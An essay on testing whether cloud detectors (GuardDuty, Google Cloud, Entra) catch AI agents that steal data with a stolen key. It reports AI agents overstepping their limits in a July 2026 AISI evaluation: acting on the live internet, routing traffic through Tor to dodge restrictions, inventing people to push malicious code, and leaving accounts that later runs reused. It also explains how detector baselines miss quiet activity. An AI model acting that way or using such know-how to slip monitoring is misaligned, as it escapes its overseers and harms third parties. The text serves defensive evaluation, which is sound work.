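A new account can also produce misleading alarms. Google Cloud's *Persistence: New API Method* describes a finding for administrative activity that is new for a principal or that it hasn't performed for a while. Nearly all activity is new in an account with no history, so the researcher's own setup work might trigger the finding as easily as the agent's actions.

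Without ordinary users, the test also can't show how many false alerts a defender would have to read to find the real one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors for recognising hijacked AI agents from the tools they call. One had an AUROC of 0.879, which looks good. But when only 2% of the records were attacks, its precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was 0.076, so about 12 of every 13 alerts were false. Changing only the mix of harmless records moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117, or from one correct alert in 26 to one in nine. The paper didn't test cloud detectors, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If the agent is the only one active in an account, almost every alert will be correct, however poor the detector is.

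### Logs, detectors and a month of ordinary work

AISI's staging copy, which had the same detection systems as its live platform, is a good model for a test account. Researchers without such a platform can build a smaller version.

In AWS, the tester could create a trail that covers every region, includes data events, and delivers its logs to a second account that the agent can't reach, so the agent can't destroy the evidence by deleting log files. AWS recommends turning on GuardDuty in all regions, even unused ones, because intruders may create resources there. The extra logging doesn't give the defender an unfair advantage, because CloudTrail's settings don't affect what GuardDuty receives.

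Google Cloud's threat detector monitors the customer's own log streams, according to *Test Event Threat Detection*. A tester who turns on optional logs to get a fuller record may therefore also make the detector stronger. It would be safer to copy the settings of the kind of customer the test represents, and to record the agent's commands separately. In Azure, the tester needs a diagnostic setting for resource logs, the relevant Defender plans and Entra's P2 licence. Without that licence, Entra labels many alerts only "Additional risk detected", so the tester wouldn't learn what had looked wrong.

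Some detectors also start slowly. Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center* says that Event Threat Detection's built-in detectors start within seconds, while Container Threat Detection can take up to 3.5 hours and VM Threat Detection up to 48 hours in a newly enrolled organisation. If a researcher enabled them all in the morning and started the agent that afternoon, some might not be running yet.

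The next step is to run ordinary activity. AWS states no learning period for GuardDuty's findings about unusual API calls, but it does explain that they summarise expected behaviour by frequency. An operation is frequent if it happens daily or weekly, infrequent if it happens a few times a month, and rare if it happens less than once a month. Two weeks of history would be too short to separate the last two groups. Thirty days seems a reasonable minimum, though nobody outside AWS can confirm that it is enough. Palo Alto Networks' detector for failed role requests also trains for 30 days.

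The activity should include more than build-bot's nightly upload. GuardDuty's findings also describe what is normal for the other users in the account, so the tester needs a few simulated administrators and perhaps a weekly inventory script. To check for a baseline, the tester can make one unusual but harmless call with a spare identity. If GuardDuty flags the call, the details of the finding will show what behaviour it treats as normal. If it doesn't, the tester can't tell whether GuardDuty has no baseline or has one but didn't rate the call as unusual enough to flag.

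Any alert on this ordinary activity is a false alarm, so the same month also provides a false-alarm rate. *AgentShield* (2026) tests a detector for compromised AI agents on 97 attack-free tasks, running each five times for a total of 485 runs, and reports the false-alarm rate with a 95% confidence interval. If 485 independent runs produced no alarms, the upper limit of that interval would be 0.8%. But repeats of the same task resemble one another, and with only 97 independent runs and no alarms, the limit would be 3.8%. For the same reason, thirty identical nights of uploads are much weaker evidence than thirty different days of work.

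### Known attacks, human experts and repeated runs

Testers also need to confirm that a known attack would raise an alert in the same account. The GuardDuty Tester can do this for some finding types. According to AWS, if a protection plan is off, the tool asks permission to turn it on for the test and turns it off again afterwards. The known attack could then raise an alert that the agent's runs could not, because the plan would be off during those runs. Until it is removed, the tool's attack machine may also raise occasional alerts about Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so researchers should remove the machine before the agent starts.

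The GuardDuty Tester can't produce AttackSequence:IAM/CompromisedCredentials, the critical finding most relevant to build-bot's stolen key. To test for this finding and the anomaly-based ones, researchers could write a script that makes the ten calls from the earlier example, using a spare identity with its own month of history. GuardDuty might not flag the script, but if it did, a lack of alerts about the agent would be more informative.

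Google offers three ways to test Event Threat Detection without a real attack. Testers can give an outside Gmail account the Owner role, look up a special test domain from a virtual machine, or enter eight wrong passwords followed by the right one. The Owner role gives the outside account control of the project, so testers need to remove it promptly. Repeating these tests after the agent's last run would show whether detection had stopped working during the experiment.

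If an agent raises alerts in 16 of 20 runs, it may be careless, or there may be no way to get from build-bot's key to the payroll file without raising alerts. Giving experienced penetration testers the same task, key, equipment and instructions about stealth could help show which explanation is right. A good comparison needs several testers, because people vary in skill and each knows the route after one success, whereas an agent can start every run with no memory of the last.

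The tester then has to wait for late alerts. Event Threat Detection generally reports within 15 minutes. Microsoft says that alerts Entra calculates in real time take 5 to 10 minutes to appear, but those it calculates offline can take up to 48 hours. A run with no alerts in the evening may therefore have one two days later. That would still count as a detection, but it would probably come too late to prevent the theft. Entra can also change or dismiss a risk afterwards, so testers should save alerts as they arrive and again after 48 hours.

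A few runs are rarely enough. If none of 10 runs raises an alert, a standard 95% confidence interval for the alert rate still extends to 28%. That upper limit falls to 16% for 20 runs without an alert and 7% for 50. Each run should have its own copy of build-bot with its own history, because GuardDuty may otherwise add new activity to an old finding. The account's baseline can still shift as the attacks accumulate, so it helps to mix agent, human and known-attack runs in random order. Testers who want to pause GuardDuty between batches should suspend it rather than disable it, because disabling it deletes its findings and settings.

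### Alerts caused by the equipment

AWS documents a medium-severity GuardDuty finding, PenTest:IAMUser/KaliLinux, for API calls made from Kali Linux. GuardDuty has similar findings for Parrot Security Linux and Pentoo Linux.

AWS's description of the finding doesn't explain how GuardDuty recognises Kali. Elastic's *AWS CLI with Kali Linux Fingerprint Identified* describes a similar rule that looks for "distrib#kali" in the userAgent field of CloudTrail's records. If a test counts medium alerts as detection, using a Kali machine could by itself reduce the rate of undetected success to zero.

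A blank run can reveal such alerts. The tester uses the agent's machine and key but makes only the calls that build-bot makes every night. Any alert must then be caused by the machine, its address or its software, or by a detector that flags build-bot's normal work. The tester can switch to an ordinary Linux machine, or to an address that build-bot has used before, and repeat the blank run until it raises no alerts.

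Deleting the Kali alerts after the test would be less reliable, because GuardDuty can combine existing findings into an attack sequence. A Kali alert might contribute to a critical finding that stays in the results after the alert itself is deleted.

The same alert can come from the equipment in one test and from the agent's choices in another.

| Alert | The equipment is the cause if | The agent is the cause if |
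|---|---|---|
| Calls from Kali Linux | The tester supplied a Kali machine | The agent set one up itself |
| Traffic through Tor | The tester's network uses Tor, or the GuardDuty Tester is still installed | The agent chose to use Tor |
| A virtual machine's credentials used outside AWS | The test software runs outside AWS and the tester gave it those credentials | The agent copied the credentials out |
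| Unusual calls by an identity | The identity has no history | The identity has a history and the agent departed from it |

Whether to remove equipment alerts also depends on the purpose of the test. A real criminal might well use Kali, so an estimate of how often careless criminals get caught should include the Kali alert, but a comparison of how stealthy two models are should not.

### Record, stop or block

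Testers also have to decide what happens when an alert arrives. They can let the agent continue and only record the alerts, end the run at the first serious alert, or have software block the agent automatically. AWS customers can automate the response with EventBridge, which passes findings to a Lambda function that acts on them. In AWS's example, the function only labels a machine as infected with cryptomining software, but a stricter function could disable a stolen key.

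Suppose a serious alert arrives in minute 7 in the earlier example, where the agent would reach its goal in minute 20.

| Rule | What happens | What the tester learns | What the tester misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | The agent reaches the goal in minute 20 | Whether it can succeed, and every alert along the way | How it would react to a defender |
| End at the first serious alert | The run ends in minute 7 | When the first serious alert arrives | Later alerts, and whether the agent would have succeeded |
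| Automatic blocking | Software disables the key soon after minute 7 | Whether the agent finds another way in | What it would have done with the key |

Recording is the best default because the tester can later work out when each run would have ended under the second rule, for any level of severity. The reverse isn't possible, since a run that ended in minute 7 has no data for minute 8. But recorded runs can't show how an agent would respond to blocking. An agent that loses its key may try something else, as the attacker in the healthcare network did for six hours, so a few runs with blocking are a useful addition.

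Automatic blocking in a test should match what a company would realistically do. With a detector as unreliable as the one Abbasi and colleagues tested, a company would block about 12 innocent sessions for each hostile one. Few companies would accept that, so a test that blocked the agent at every medium alert could overstate real defences. Blocking also depends on the type of alert. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, a policy can respond to a real-time alert during sign-in. If Entra judges a user risky only afterwards, the policy takes effect the next time that user authenticates, so an agent that is already signed in might be able to finish its work.

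### The AISI incident of July 2026

A test also needs separate monitoring for actions outside the target. AISI's July 2026 incident shows why, although it happened during tests on simulated networks, not a test of cloud detection. AISI was using seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

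In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, which the agent was using to get around restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, so the alert may have come as much as three days after the first of these actions.

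AISI had general-purpose monitoring but wasn't watching the evaluation as it ran. The alert depended on the agent's use of Tor, so an agent that contacted the same people through an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI found the full set of cases only afterwards, when software scanned the transcripts and experts analysed them. It is now adding real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the scope of a test, along with finer controls on internet access.

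The test's instructions also contributed. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task to solve it. But some agents exceeded the scope even with correct instructions, so better wording alone would not have been enough.

The incident also shows how one run can affect another. An agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token left by another company's agent. In a detection test, a run that starts with leftover access like this might need fewer calls and raise fewer alerts. Testers therefore need to remove everything an agent has created, inside and outside the account, before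 treating the next run as independent.

OpenAI describes another accident in the same announcement, in which a model broke into a real website. Irregular had told models they had no internet access, but its test environment was connected by mistake, and a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. Cloud tests carry the same risk when their fictional companies have plausible names, so testers should use domains they own and block connections to everything else.

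The cloud provider may also mistake the test for a real attack, so testers need to check the provider's penetration testing rules. AWS once offered a session on how to generate findings without being flagged by its abuse team.

### What a test report should contain

The results are easier to interpret if the report shows the agent and the human experts side by side. The figures below are invented, and "serious" means medium severity or higher.

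| Item | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 10 |
| Runs that reached the goal | 12 | 6 |
| Successful runs with a timely serious alert | 9 | 3 |
| Undetected success, with 95% interval | 15% (5% to 36%) | 30% (11% to 60%) |
| Median time to first serious alert, in runs that had one | 11 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Runs by most severe alert: none / low / medium / high / critical | 1 / 3 / 9 / 5 / 2 | 1 / 3 / 4 / 2 / 0 |
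| Serious false alarms in 30 days of ordinary activity | 3 | 3, from the same account |
| Serious alerts in blank runs | 0 | 0 |

The experts' rate of undetected success is twice the agent's, but the intervals overlap too much to show who is stealthier. The difference in time to first alert might be more informative, although a median that leaves out runs without a serious alert isn't a fair comparison. The report should therefore also give the number of such runs, here 4 each for the agent and the experts.

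The table counts runs instead of findings because a raw count of findings could be too low or too high. GuardDuty merges repeated activity, and it copies security-relevant IAM events to every region where it is on, so the same call might produce findings in several regions.

Testers should record when each call was made and when its alert reached the defender. Wachdorf and Champlin (2026), in *Measuring and Tracking Detection Latency to Uplevel SecOps*, warn that many security products lack built-in measures that link an event to the moment it was detected. If testers record only one timestamp, readers could be unsure whether a reported detection time of "11 minutes" includes the delay in delivering the alert.

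The report needs to list the dates of the runs, the response rule, the protection plans and log settings in each region, the length of the ordinary activity, and the results of the known attacks below the table, because nobody could repeat the test without them.

### Detectors that change

Even with them, a later test may give a different result. According to the China edition of AWS's GuardDuty guide, AWS added a finding type in July 2026 for temporary credentials that belong to a container task but are used from a different AWS account. In September, AWS extended it to credentials from Lambda functions. An agent that used a function's credentials from a different account could have avoided this finding in August and triggered it in October without behaving any differently.

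AWS also retires finding types. Its guide to testing GuardDuty uses an alert about a privileged container to test email notifications, but AWS retired this type on 29 May 2026. A researcher who followed the guide now would probably get no email and might wrongly blame the notifications. Providers can also rename findings. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Security Command Center release notes* listed new names for two categories of finding about AI models, so a scoring script that searched for the old names would miss these findings.

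AWS gives dates for changes like these, but it says its engineers continually revise existing detections, and the document history doesn't list each adjustment to the anomaly model. Researchers can't correct for this later by running old logs through the new version, because GuardDuty takes its data directly from AWS as events happen. But they can repeat the same scripted attack with every batch. If the alerts for that attack change, the detector or the baseline has probably changed, and comparisons with earlier agents become doubtful.

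Preparation also makes the test more expensive. A month of ordinary activity before the first attack would use up GuardDuty's 30-day free trial, and the human experts would probably cost far more than the model tokens.

### Emulators for volume, real accounts for calibration

A mixed design could reduce these costs. The tester would run the agent hundreds of times on an emulator, group the runs by a simple measure of noise, and repeat a sample from each group in a real account.

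For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 400 of 500 emulator runs. Published detection rules flag 300 of the successful runs as noisy and leave 100 as quiet. The tester then replays 20 runs of each kind in a prepared AWS account, where 18 of the noisy runs and 6 of the quiet ones produce a timely alert. The estimated share of all successful runs with a timely alert is

(300/400 × 18/20) + (100/400 × 6/20) = 75%

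Since the agent succeeds in 80% of runs, its estimated rate of undetected success is 80% × 25% = 20%. Results from the emulator alone would only have shown that this rate was between 0% and 80%. The estimate is still rough, because with 6 alerts in 20 quiet runs, the true alert rate for quiet runs could be from about 15% to 52%.

The tester can replay the recorded calls or let the agent start again in the real account. A replay tests how the detector reacts to a known sequence, but it repeats any mistakes caused by the emulator. Some calls will also fail unless the tester replaces the resource names. A new run shows how the agent responds to real delays, refusals and logs. If the agent's calls differ greatly from those it made on the emulator, even a large number of emulator runs is a poor basis for the estimate.

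The mixed design is also safer, because the tester can cut off the internet for most runs and closely supervise the few in the real account. But it can miss rare behaviour. If an agent left its target in 1 run out of 100, 40 runs in the real account would have a 67% chance of never showing it.

Emulators are most useful for comparing versions of one agent and for choosing which runs to repeat in an expensive real-account test. The noise score needs to be recalibrated when the detector changes and for each new model, since a new model may produce the same score with very different calls. If noisy and quiet runs raise alerts equally often in the real account, the noise score does not predict detection, and the emulator provides only a success rate.
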